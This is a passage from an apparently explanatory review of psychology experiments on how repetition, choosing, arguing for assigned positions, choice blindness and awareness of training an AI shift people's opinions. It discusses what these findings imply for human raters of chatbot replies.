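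One experiment used 35 groups of four students who leaned the same way on five political issues. The students met in pairs for one minute at a time, and each spoke for 30 seconds on an issue set by a schedule. Students' final ratings on an issue were 0.09 points more extreme for each additional time they spoke about it (p < .02), or about half a point out of 14 for someone who spoke six times. Hearing an opinion more often had no significant effect, but each additional person a student heard it from added 0.21 points (p = .051).

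In a second experiment, 44 groups of three talked more freely, and each statement added 0.29 points. In half the groups, the researchers had secretly asked one member to reuse the others' arguments. Each statement added 0.44 points in those groups, compared with 0.14 in groups whose members were supposed to avoid repeating each other. The difference was significant only after the researchers removed a group that had almost nothing to say about any issue. People also had some choice over how often they spoke, so some may have spoken more because they were becoming more enthusiastic. The fixed schedule in the pair experiment rules out that explanation, but the effect there was much smaller.

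Brauer and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people feel validated when others adopt their arguments. If so, people were responding to apparent approval as well as to their own repetition. A meeting in which raters repeat each other's reasons for a verdict could then strengthen their opinions more than labeling alone would.

### A stronger feeling or a higher number

All these experiments measured extremity with numbers, and participants had to decide what the numbers meant. *Real or Artifact?*, Norris's 2011 doctoral thesis at Queen's University in Canada, gives the example of someone who is certain that they like Timex watches but likes them only mildly. Asked to rate their liking from 1 to 7, they might choose 7 because they are sure of their answer. If repetition makes people more confident, it could raise their ratings in this way while their liking stays the same. The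 separation claim would then be true of repetition.

Norris repeated the color experiment with 611 students. Between three and eight viewings of a character, their average confidence rose from 5.90 to 6.45 out of 9, and the average extremity of their answers rose from 2.37 to 2.54 out of 4. Better memory is an unlikely explanation, because the true shades had an average extremity of 2.22, so the answers were moving away from the truth.

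In a second experiment, with 293 students, some rated the remembered color on a numbered scale. The others picked it from a row of nine shades, which they were unlikely to mistake for a scale of confidence.

| Times seen | Extremity, numbers | Extremity, shades | Confidence, numbers | Confidence, shades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.53 | 2.66 | 5.77 | 5.85 |
| 5 | 2.59 | 2.61 | 6.24 | 6.06 |
| 8 | 2.65 | 2.62 | 6.51 | 6.42 |

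Confidence rose with both scales, but extremity rose only with the numbered one. One would expect this if repetition had changed how people used the numbers but not how they remembered the colors. However, the difference between the scales is only just significant (p = .05), and although the shades removed the rise in extremity, they did not make answers less extreme overall.

Another of Norris's results counts against the idea that people confuse the two questions. In the larger experiment, some students rated their confidence immediately after each color, which should have made it obvious that the color scale did not measure confidence. Their color ratings still became more extreme with repetition. Norris also found that more confident answers tended to be more extreme even on the shade scale, and concluded that people's judgments probably changed along with their use of the numbers. That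 analysis is weaker evidence than the averages in the table because the experiment did not vary confidence independently.

Opinions are harder to test in this way because researchers can't print swatches that show degrees of support for nuclear power. They could ask what people would give up for a cause, but the experiments with gambles show that prices can be distorted too. Norris describes an experiment by Judd, Drake, Downing and Krosnick in which repeatedly stating an opinion on one issue also made people's opinions more extreme on a related issue, but not on an unrelated one. People had not practiced an answer on the related issue, so habit is a poor explanation. They may still have felt more confident about the related issue because it came to mind more easily.

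### Surveys that keep asking

Downing and colleagues measured opinions within a single session and suspected that the effect would fade. Survey panels, in which researchers question the same people for months or years, can show longer-term effects. Researchers call any change caused by repeated questioning "panel conditioning." According to one theory, people think about the questions between surveys and form firmer, more consistent opinions.

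Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024), in *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes*, studied the effects of repeated questioning in an Australian panel whose members had answered the same questions about social cohesion in four waves. Across 33 questions, answers were almost as likely to become less consistent as more consistent. Answers to related questions fitted together better over time for two of the five attitudes measured, worse for one and about the same for the other two. Panel members' answers also became slightly more socially desirable, although one might expect people to become franker as they get used to a survey.

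Practice may affect whether people give an opinion more than which opinion they give. In *Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions*, Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel (2013) compared experienced survey respondents with novices on hard questions about preferences. The novices said "don't know" significantly more often, but the researchers found no systematic difference between the preferences the two groups expressed. Pew Research Center likewise found no sign that belonging to its American panel had biased estimates of party loyalty or voting, though it slightly increased voter registration.

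The rise in registration is an example of the question-behavior effect, in which asking people about something changes what they do. Wood, Conner and Miles (2016), in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, combined 116 tests in which researchers asked people what they intended or expected to do. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations, which would raise the share of people doing something from 50 percent to about 60 percent. Wood and colleagues found little support for the idea that the questions work by making attitudes come to mind more easily.

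Later evidence suggests a smaller effect, at least on health behavior. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomized trials with more than 104,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.06, enough to raise the share of people who do something from 50 percent to 52 or 53 percent. It also found evidence of publication bias, meaning that studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. The average effect was 0.09 in the 37 trials without a preregistered plan and −0.02 (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04) in the six with one.

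Results varied considerably across those six trials, and the effect was still 0.07 in the 22 trials that Miles and colleagues rated least prone to bias. So being asked may sometimes change what people do, but probably not by much. Even when it does, the question may have worked as a reminder. Someone who fills in a questionnaire about flossing may floss that night because it is on their mind, without caring any more about their teeth than before.

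## Choosing between options that were rated equal

A rater who thinks two chatbot replies are equally good usually still has to pick one, and may like that reply more afterward. If so, asking for a preference helps create it, even when the rater is asked only once and has had no training. Psychologists have studied this possibility since the 1950s, mostly with household goods, posters and snacks.

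### Toasters and radios

In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, Brehm (1956) had 225 female students rate eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, from 1 to 8. The students believed they were helping with consumer research and would receive a product as payment. Most then chose between two of the products. The experimenter boxed the chosen product, put it with the student's belongings and later asked her to rate all eight again.

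Ratings of the chosen product tended to rise, and ratings of the rejected one tended to fall. The table shows how much the gap between them grew, after correcting for the tendency of extreme ratings to move toward the middle.

| | Products first rated about 1 point apart | Products first rated 2 or 3 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Students who read nothing new about the two products | 0.92 | 0.62 |
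| Students who read about their good and bad points | 0.79 | 0.11 |

Another 30 students received a product without choosing it, and their ratings of it did not change on average. Owning something was therefore not enough to make people like it more.

Brehm's explanation came from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. Someone who takes the toaster has given up everything good about the radio and accepted everything bad about the toaster. Knowing this conflicts with the decision and makes the person uncomfortable, so they come to see the toaster as better and the radio as worse. The discomfort should be greatest when the products are almost equally attractive. If he was right, the choice changes the preference, and the separation claim is false for an everyday way of finding out what people want, which is to have them choose.

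### How the gap can grow when no value moves

More than fifty years later, Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that Brehm's method would produce this result even if preferences never changed. Suppose a toaster is truly worth 5.5 to someone and a radio 4.5. Ratings are a little random, and this person happens to rate both 5. Offered a choice, they take the toaster. When they rate the products again, the random errors are different, and on average the ratings are 5.5 and 4.5. The gap has grown from 0 to 1, even though the person values both products the same as before.

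People sometimes pick the option they like less, which makes the false effect smaller. If d is the true difference between two products that received the same rating, and p is the chance of picking the better one, the gap between the chosen and the rejected product grows on average by

$$p \times d - (1-p) \times d = (2p-1)\,d$$

With d = 1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 73 percent chance of picking the better product, so the gap grows by 0.46. The gap stays at zero only if people choose at random or if equal ratings always mean equal liking.

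The same reasoning applies to choices. In an experiment that Chen and Risen discuss, four-year-olds who had seemed to like three stickers equally chose one, A, over another, B. They then chose between B and the third sticker, C. They picked B only 37 percent of the time, and the researchers concluded that rejecting B had made the children like it less. But a child who already preferred A to B must rank the three stickers ABC, ACB or CAB. C beats B in two of these three orders, so a child with fixed preferences should pick B only about a third of the time.

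Brehm's students had usually rated one of their two products higher, and he dropped 48 students who then chose the one they had rated lower. The remaining students' choices agreed with their first ratings, so they probably preferred the chosen product more strongly than those ratings implied. Brehm found that the excluded students' ratings had, if anything, also moved toward what they chose. That doesn't answer the objection, because someone who rates the toaster higher but takes the radio probably liked the radio more than they had said. His correction for drift doesn't help either, since he estimated it from products that nobody had chosen or rejected.

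Comparing hard choices with easy ones cannot show whether choosing changes preferences. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated people whose preferences never changed. The gap between ratings of the chosen and rejected items still grew after choices between equally rated items, but hardly at all after choices between a liked and a disliked item, which is the pattern dissonance theory predicts. The gap hardly grew after the easy choices because choosing an item rated 8 over one rated 2 reveals almost nothing that the ratings had not already shown.

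Chen and Risen also offered a general proof. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the proof is incorrect as stated, though it can be repaired in a particular case. The toaster example does not depend on the proof, and Chen and Risen found the same false effect in real data.

### Asking for the choice last

To measure the false effect, Chen and Risen had a control group make the choice after the second round of judgments. A choice made afterward cannot have changed those judgments, but it still reveals which item the person liked better. Any growth in the gap in this group must come from the statistical artifact, and researchers can subtract it from the growth in people who chose earlier.

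Students ranked 15 art prints, chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth, and ranked all 15 again. The control group ranked the prints twice before choosing. The table shows how many places the chosen and rejected prints moved apart.

| Prize | People | Chose before the second ranking | Chose after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One poster from among 12 choices | 80 | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| The chosen poster, guaranteed | 100 | 1.94 | 0.94 |

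The prints moved apart significantly in both control groups. In the experiment with 12 choices, the two groups did not differ significantly, perhaps because people had little reason to justify a choice that would probably not get them the poster. When the prize was guaranteed, choosing first roughly doubled the movement, but the difference was just short of significant (p = .06).

Many researchers have since used this control or similar ones. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoided the artifact, with 2,191 participants in all. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). Izuma and Murayama had earlier estimated the effect at 0.26 from only four studies, and cited an average of 0.61 for studies that did not remove the artifact.

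Enisman and colleagues reached a similar answer with several methods, one of them Bayesian, and found no evidence that publication bias explained it. The effect is therefore hard to dismiss as the artifact Chen and Risen described. Still, the studies averaged only about 51 participants, and tests for publication bias can miss unpublished studies that found no effect. A large experiment with a plan fixed in advance would be more convincing.

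### Lotteries with one sensible answer

In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) ran such an experiment, but on a different kind of choice. To decide at random which option each person would choose first, they made one option plainly better. Other researchers had instead misled people about what they had chosen.

One of their lotteries paid £4.20 with a probability of 40 percent and £1.40 otherwise. Some participants chose between this target lottery and a copy with only a 35 percent chance of the larger prize. Anyone who wants more money should take the target. Other participants saw a copy with a 45 percent chance, so they should have rejected the target. In other versions, the copy had different prizes. Everyone then chose between the target and a new lottery, which paid £3.50 with a probability of 46 percent and £1.60 otherwise.

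Chance had determined whether people chose or rejected the target, so their first choice didn't depend on their taste for risk. If choosing something makes people like it, those who had chosen the target should have been more likely to choose it later than those who had rejected it. Each person made eight choices of each kind, and the researchers paid out one of the 16 at random. A journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected any data.

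The researchers recruited 720 people for the two groups and, as planned, excluded anyone who had ever picked a plainly worse lottery. Of the 586 who remained, those who had chosen the targets later picked them an average of 6.05 times out of 8, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times (p = 0.37). A separate group that had never seen the targets before picked them an average of 6.06 times.

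In four of the eight pairs, between 86 and 98 percent of people picked the target whatever they had done earlier, which left little room for an increase. In the other four pairs, which were better tests, people picked the target about 60 percent of the time after choosing it and 58 percent after rejecting it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned for 650 usable participants, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and ended up with slightly fewer. They would very probably have detected an effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

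### Why both findings can be right

Participants who took the better copy of a lottery gave nothing up. Festinger's theory predicts no discomfort in that case, and so no change, which means the lottery experiment does not contradict it. The result does count against the idea that people work out what they like from what they have done. Alós-Ferrer and Granic illustrate this idea with a shopper who vaguely remembers buying a shampoo, assumes there was a good reason and buys it again. Their participants could have reasoned this way about the lotteries but apparently didn't. A combined test would have to randomize choices that involve a real sacrifice, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic say it remains unresolved how to do this with economic choices.

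The options also differed. A lottery's chances and prizes are all on the screen, whereas someone rating a chocolate bar must decide what to consider. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (Lee and Pezzulo, 2026) gives the example of a person who rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally, mainly for taste. Choosing between them makes the person think about health, and they take the orange. When they rate the two again, they are still thinking about health, so the orange scores higher.

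An earlier analysis that Lee and Pezzulo describe supports this kind of account. If the gap grew only because of random error, ratings from before and after a choice should be equally informative about the choice, but the later ratings were more informative. The person with the orange may care about taste and health exactly as before and have only remembered to consider both. In that case the separation claim would be true, and the second rating might even express the person's values better. But the person might instead have started to care more about health, and an overall rating of the orange isn't enough to tell which happened.

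Differences in measurement probably matter less. Most studies of this effect asked how much people liked things, while Alós-Ferrer and Granic looked at later choices. But *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (2024) reports a similar effect in choices alone. In long series of food decisions, the best predictions came from assuming that each choice raised the value of the chosen item and lowered that of the rejected one.

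Real payment does not explain the conflict either. In *Endogenous Formation of Preferences* (Voigt, Murawski and Bode, 2017), people who had not eaten for four hours bid for snacks. After a hard choice, they bid more for the snack they had chosen and less for the one they had rejected, even with the artifact removed, but only when they might really get to buy and eat the snacks. The study found no effect when the choices and bids were hypothetical, possibly because careless answers hid it.

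### A week after the decision

Researchers can test whether a choice changes what people care about by asking about the reasons for it. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007) had 28 students imagine choosing between two jobs. One paid $800 above the industry average and offered more vacation, but came with a cubicle and a 35-minute commute. The other had a private office and an 18-minute commute, but paid $600 below average and offered little vacation. The students rated each feature from −5 to +5 and weighted salary, vacation, office and commute from 0 to 8. They did this before seeing the offers, just after choosing, and a week later.

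| | Before | Just after choosing | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far feature ratings favored the chosen job | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Weight of the aspects in which it was better | 5.7 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Weight of the aspects in which it was worse | 5.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |

The ratings moved toward the chosen job and then back. Chen and Risen's artifact does not explain this, because a preference that had been there all along should still have shown in the ratings a week later. But a passing mood could explain it, if it affected both the choice and the ratings made at the same time.

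The weights recovered less clearly. After choosing a job, students gave less weight to its drawbacks, and a week later that weight had hardly risen. The difference between the weights given to the job's advantages and drawbacks shrank from 1.3 points to 0.4, but mainly because the advantages were given less weight too. Weights are closer to values than ratings of a cubicle are, so the claim that everything returned to normal is too strong for an experiment on 28 people.

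In a second experiment, 82 students made two job choices and rated the features again 10 to 15 minutes later. The ratings returned to their earlier level in three of the four groups of students, grouped by the job they had picked. They did not in the largest group, which had taken the better-paid job with the cubicle. Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation, but suggest that people may think differently when they make sacrifices for money.

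The wording of the questions is a further problem. Just after the choice, the questionnaire asked about a cubicle at a named company, and students could reasonably have found it more acceptable because that company paid well. The other questionnaires asked about a cubicle in general, so the ratings could have returned to their earlier levels because the earlier wording returned. Simon and colleagues reply that this would not easily explain why ratings of the features as a whole moved in the predicted direction.

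Other studies disagree about how long such shifts last. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes two early experiments, in which ratings of books stayed shifted for at least 30 minutes but ratings of jobs were back to normal after 90. In Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, people still gave higher ratings to holiday destinations they had picked in hard choices about three years earlier. However, only nine people in that group came back, and the artifact would also produce a lasting difference. The study included a control group that chose last, but Izuma and Murayama object that its members chose about three years after their first ratings, when their choices may have been more or less random than they would have been earlier. They also note that the study reports no significant difference between the groups at the later date.

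Simon and colleagues expect shifts to fade when people have no reason to think about a decision again, and give grading exams as an example. Judging one pair of chatbot replies after another seems similar. But they expect more lasting effects when people encounter something new, as first-time parents do when they compare strollers. A rater who has never had to weigh a reply's honesty against its tact may be in that position during the first weeks of the job.

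## People who defend answers that are not their own

People in those experiments at least made the choices themselves, but raters often have to give answers they would not have chosen. Under the *Safe RLHF-V* guidelines, for example, a rater may have to give a 0 for helpfulness to a warning they thought was the most helpful thing to say. If the developer also wants a written reason, the rater has to defend that score.

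Psychologists have studied people who argue for an assigned position and people who defend an answer they wrongly believe they gave. Opinions shift in both cases, but probably for different reasons. Ordinary rater training is much more likely to involve the first case.

### Essays in favor of higher fees

The best-known early experiment is in Festinger and Carlsmith's *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). Male students at Stanford spent an hour loading spools onto a tray and turning pegs. The experimenter then paid some of them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. Afterward, an interviewer who did not know which students had been paid asked the students to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). The average rating was −0.45 among students who were not asked to lie, −0.05 among those paid $20 and +1.35 among those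 paid $1.

Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance explains this result. Twenty dollars was a good reason to say something untrue, but a student who had done so for a dollar could remove the inconsistency between statement and belief by deciding that the tasks had been fun. However, each average comes from only 20 students. The researchers dropped 11 others, including six who refused the job, told the woman the truth or wanted to phone her and explain. People who resist are probably the least likely to change their minds, so leaving them out could exaggerate the effect.

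Later researchers usually varied how free students felt to refuse, instead of how much money they were offered. They asked students to write an essay against their own view, and either reminded them that they could refuse or simply told them to write it. Psychologists call this method induced compliance. Dissonance theorists expected opinions to change more among students who felt free, because those students could not blame the experimenter for what they wrote. Many experiments seemed to confirm this, but they were small. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues found 104 such studies, with a median of 13.5 people per condition (*When Replication Fails*, 2024).

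*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test, with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Nearly all the students read that their university was considering a substantial increase in tuition fees, while two laboratories used other unpopular policies, such as classes at 6 a.m. Some students wrote arguments for the policy after the experimenter reminded them that they could refuse, and others were told to write them. A control group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into. Everyone had up to five minutes to write. All the students gave their opinion of the policy just afterward, and most had also given it at least a week earlier.

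| | Argued for the policy, free to refuse | Argued for the policy, on instruction | Wrote about other policies, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy beforehand (1 to 9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Average rise in support | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Arguing for the policy raised support by about half a point (0.31 standard deviations) more than writing about something else did. Being free to refuse made no detectable difference (0.02 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.07 to 0.11). This time the main analysis included students who refused to write or argued for the wrong side, and excluding them gave the same pattern.

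After arguing for the policy, the students still showed little support for it, averaging only 2.6 out of 9. Support also rose in the control group, perhaps because students who start near the bottom of a scale have little room to move down. Nobody asked the students again later, so the effect of the essay may have faded within a day.

Defenders of the older result reply that the experiment did not make anyone feel forced. Students who were told what to write rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt responsible for their essays too. Sleegers and colleagues answer that nine earlier studies reported even higher ratings in the same condition, yet researchers took those studies as support for the theory. A reanalysis by Pauer and colleagues found that, among students who argued for higher fees, those who felt freer ended up more favorable to the increase. But students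 who strongly opposed higher fees may have felt less free and also changed their minds less, which would produce the same correlation.

### Discomfort or good arguments

The essays changed students' opinions, but freedom to refuse made no difference. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers said the change in opinions "tends to support the core hypothesis" of dissonance theory. Students who argued for the policy reported more conflict and discomfort than the control group. But among those free to refuse, the students who felt worst ended up least favorable to the policy, and Vaidis and colleagues found no evidence that discomfort had caused the change. This doesn't refute the theory, since the strongest opponents may have felt worst and been hardest to persuade.

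A simpler explanation is self-persuasion. The students spent several minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees, and some may have convinced them. Festinger and Carlsmith describe earlier experiments by Janis and King that support this. People who improvised a speech for a view they rejected moved toward that view more than people who only listened to the speech, or who read out a prepared text and concentrated on their delivery.

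The students may have changed only their beliefs, like the rater who learned that the car swerves. For example, a student who wants good teaching at a low price may not have considered that higher fees could pay for more teachers.

### Debaters with randomly assigned sides

Competitive debaters have to argue for whichever side they get. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) reports field experiments at four international debating competitions, two in person and two online. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and debated 19 motions. The organizers assigned sides at random, and debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, without research. They filled in one survey just before the debate and another just after.

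In the surveys, debaters gave the probability that a factual statement related to their motion was true. For a motion regretting the EU's introduction of freedom of movement, the statement was that more than 35 percent of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. Debaters also estimated how likely their side was to do better than the other in the parallel debates on the same motion, excluding their own debate. Finally, they divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion, such as a group that campaigns for free movement.

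For the first two questions, debaters had a financial reason to report what they really believed. Their chance of winning a cash prize was

$$1 - (R - r)^2$$

where r is the probability they reported and R is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Someone who thinks that a statement is 60 percent likely to be true has a 76 percent chance of the prize if they report 60 percent. If they report 80 percent because it would help their side, the chance falls to 72 percent.

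Debaters leaned toward the side they had drawn before anyone had spoken. The effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation for both factual beliefs and confidence in their side. It was about as large after an hour of debate, although debaters by then knew more arguments for the other side. Multiplying the prize by ten did not significantly reduce it either. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, the effect arises partly because debaters work harder to find arguments for their own side and then fail to allow for this when they judge which side is stronger.

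Donations to charity reflect people's values more closely than their estimates of survey results do, and the researchers found only weak evidence of a shift in donations. The first version of the paper, *Self-Persuasion* (2019), covered two competitions and reported that debaters became more willing to donate to causes aligned with their side of the debate. This finding weakened when the researchers added two more competitions.

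So the side that debaters drew clearly affected what they believed, but had little clear effect on which causes they supported. This fits the separation claim fairly well, as long as changes in belief do not count against it. But dividing €10 is a rough measure of what someone cares about, and debaters are unusual in regularly arguing for views they reject. The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies. More experienced debaters also shifted less in their factual beliefs, though not in their confidence. Raters who have never argued for an assigned position might therefore shift more.

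### Political answers moved across the line

The essay writers and debaters knew that someone else had chosen their position. In experiments on choice blindness, people defend an answer they mistakenly believe is their own. In the original study, published in 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes presented the other face as their choice. People noticed only 13 percent of these swaps at the time, and they often explained why they preferred a face they had turned down.

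Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, used the same trick on political opinions. At Lund University, 140 people used a tablet to mark, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as that the state should take over Sweden's elementary schools from local authorities. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The tablet had secretly moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale, so that someone who had opposed the change to schools now appeared to support it.

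Everyone read the four statements aloud and said what their mark meant. Half of them also explained why they held that view. Anyone who thought a mark was wrong could press a button to change it, and the experimenter pointed this out if they hesitated. People corrected 48 percent of the altered answers and accepted the rest. They answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week, and only then learned about the trick. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 232 people, who corrected 50 percent of the altered answers.

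The table combines both experiments and shows how many points people's later answers had moved from their original answers toward the false one.

| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the false answer and gave reasons | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Accepted the false answer without giving reasons | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Corrected the false answer after being asked for reasons | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Corrected the false answer without being asked for reasons | 3.0 | 1.5 |

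In the first experiment, 41 percent of the changed answers that people had accepted were still on the opposite side of the scale a week later. Only 12 percent of the answers that the tablet had not changed had switched sides.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the false answers. The tablet picked the answers to alter at random, but people more often accepted alterations to opinions they had been less sure of, and those opinions may drift anyway. A fairer comparison counts every altered answer, including those that people corrected, and it shows a much smaller shift than the table does. In the first experiment, altered answers moved 12.8 points further than unaltered ones within minutes, and were still 4.6 points further away after a week. In the replication, the differences were 12.1 and 7.3 points.

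The same problem affects the finding about reasons. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who explained it moved about 10 points further, a significant difference in both experiments. Across all the altered answers, however, being asked for reasons added only about 3 points, and the effect was not significant in either experiment. This may be partly because people who had to give reasons corrected more of the answers, 53 percent against 44 percent in the first experiment. Trying to defend a position may have helped some of them notice that it wasn't theirs.

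Memory could also account for some of the shift. People who saw an altered mark on the tablet may have remembered it a few minutes later and tried to be consistent. Strandberg and colleagues point out that the early shift was about half the distance the tablet had moved the answers, as if people had averaged their original answer with the false one. Memory of the mark is a less convincing explanation for the shift a week later, but it is still possible.

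This is still some of the stronger evidence against the separation claim, because the change lasted a week and concerned real political issues. But the researchers measured the change using the same statements and a similar scale, and did not test whether people would vote differently or give money to a different cause. They also leave open whether false answers could change deeper values, such as how altruistic or patriotic someone is.

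### Raters who got the wrong reply back

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to ratings of chatbot replies. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each compared 20 pairs of replies. After ten of the comparisons, a new page showed one reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of those ten pages, the reply shown was the one the person had rejected. The raters pointed this out in only 18 of the 200 cases, or 9 percent.

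In one case, a rater picked a reply that linked Lucifer's title, the morning star, to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised it for being "specific and accurate".

Wu writes that choice blindness changes preferences as well as hiding them, but the evidence for this comes from other experiments. In one, people became more likely to choose a face that researchers had falsely presented as their earlier choice. In another, altered survey answers shifted voting intentions. Wu measured only whether raters noticed the swap. The raters never judged the same pair again, so the study cannot show whether their preferences changed, even briefly.

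A rater who doesn't object to a swap may still have noticed it. In 34.5 percent of the cases, the rater's reason fitted the reply they had originally chosen better than the one they were shown. Altogether, 40 percent of the raters showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected described them in a final questionnaire. Wu also cites a 2025 study by Grassi and colleagues that measured people's pupils and found signs that some notice a swap without mentioning it. People earning money on a website may assume that a mismatch is a software fault and carry on.

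Wu argues that it makes no difference to a developer whether raters silently notice the error, because a rater who doesn't object leaves the wrong label in the data either way. But it matters a great deal for the separation claim, because a rater who knows that the page is wrong has no false belief about what they chose, and so no reason to adopt the wrong choice as their own. Only 21 percent of the explanations clearly drew on the content of the wrong reply. Another 35.5 percent, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match to either reply.

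The page also made mistakes easy because it showed one reply without its label and gave no way to look back at the other. Wu notes that professional rating software often keeps both replies visible. Someone who reads two short replies about the morning star can forget which was which even if they had a good reason for their choice.

### Whose answer the rater thinks it is

Self-persuasion works through arguments, so it can affect people who know a position is not theirs. Choice blindness may work through inference. According to Daryl Bem's theory of self-perception, people partly work out their own attitudes as they would a stranger's, by looking at what they have said and done. If someone believes they supported state-run schools ten minutes ago, that is some evidence that they support them now, and much better evidence than an essay they wrote because a researcher told them to.

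The fee experiment fits this distinction. If students had been inferring their opinions from their essays, those who felt free to refuse should have moved further than those who wrote on instruction, but they did not. In the Swedish experiments, by contrast, people moved toward a false answer even when nobody had asked them to argue for it. They may have thought of arguments silently, but inference or memory seems more likely to explain most of the shift. Among people who accepted a false answer and explained it, those who talked longer did not move further, which also suggests that the shift did not depend on how much they argued.

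Alós-Ferrer and Granic found no sign that people inferred their preferences for lotteries from their earlier choices. But someone deciding who should run the schools has less information than someone looking at a lottery, and so may rely more on a remembered answer.

Ordinary rater training gives little opportunity for this kind of inference. Trainers tell raters that the rule comes from the developer and don't normally lie to them about which labels they chose. But a rater who has applied the same rule for months might remember the labels but forget the instruction, and conclude that they have always disliked cautious replies. None of these experiments tested that possibility.

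People can persuade themselves of a view just by being asked to give reasons for it. The lessons in the delivery game offered little that could persuade anyone, because subjects mostly learned to add up points. But when a trainer tells a rater the approved verdict on two chatbot replies and asks why it is right, the rater's task is much like that of the students who argued for higher fees. Knowing that the verdict came from someone else probably does little to protect the rater, since students who were instructed to write changed their opinions as much as those who could refuse.

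Judging by the debaters, such a rater's beliefs would change more easily than their values. After explaining many times why warnings are unhelpful, a rater might start to think users rarely benefit from them, but still care about users' safety as much as before. Developers who also want raters' own opinions could lower the risk by asking them which guideline supports a label, rather than why the winning reply is better.

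## Players who know that their decisions train an AI

Raters know that an AI system will learn from their answers. Knowing this might change their answers even if nobody teaches them a rule or gives them a position to defend. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, of Washington University in St. Louis (WashU), tested this with a bargaining game in which insisting on fairness costs money.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept $2 out of $10, but many people turn down low offers. In *The human dorsal anterior cingulate facilitates acceptance of unfair offers*, a brain-imaging study of 63 people, responders rejected 44 percent of offers that gave them less than the proposer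 and 3 percent of the rest.

### Turning down money to teach a lesson

The basic design comes from *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023). People recruited online played 24 rounds as responders, half with an AI as the proposer and half with another person. They received offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers classed anything up to $3 as unfair. Some players learned beforehand that their decisions would train an AI, which they would face in a second session within a few weeks. In every round, they saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The control group also knew about the second session, but heard nothing about training.

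Players in the training group might have rejected low offers just to get better ones later. A second experiment therefore added a group whose AI would face only other participants, not the person who had trained it. The table shows how much less often each group accepted unfair offers than the control group did, in standard deviations calculated from the test statistics.

| Experiment | Who would face the trained AI | Players (training / control) | Drop in acceptance of unfair offers | p |
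|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The player | 110 / 103 | 0.36 | .01 |
| Second | The player | 127 / 101 | 0.62 | < .001 |
| Second | Other people | 107 / 101 | 0.69 | < .001 |

The two training groups in the second experiment did not differ detectably (p = .69), so people gave up money about as readily when only strangers would benefit. They also treated low offers from an AI much like low offers from a person.

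Players who rejected unfair offers gave up little money, however. The researchers drew one round at random and paid 5 percent of what the player had earned in it. Turning down $2 meant losing 10 cents if that round was drawn, and a player who rejected every unfair offer lost about 5 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less willing to give up larger sums, since responders in other experiments accepted more unfair offers when the stakes were higher.

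*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments on the same question, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the WashU news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again rejected unfair offers more often when they thought they were training an AI proposer, whether or not they could benefit directly.

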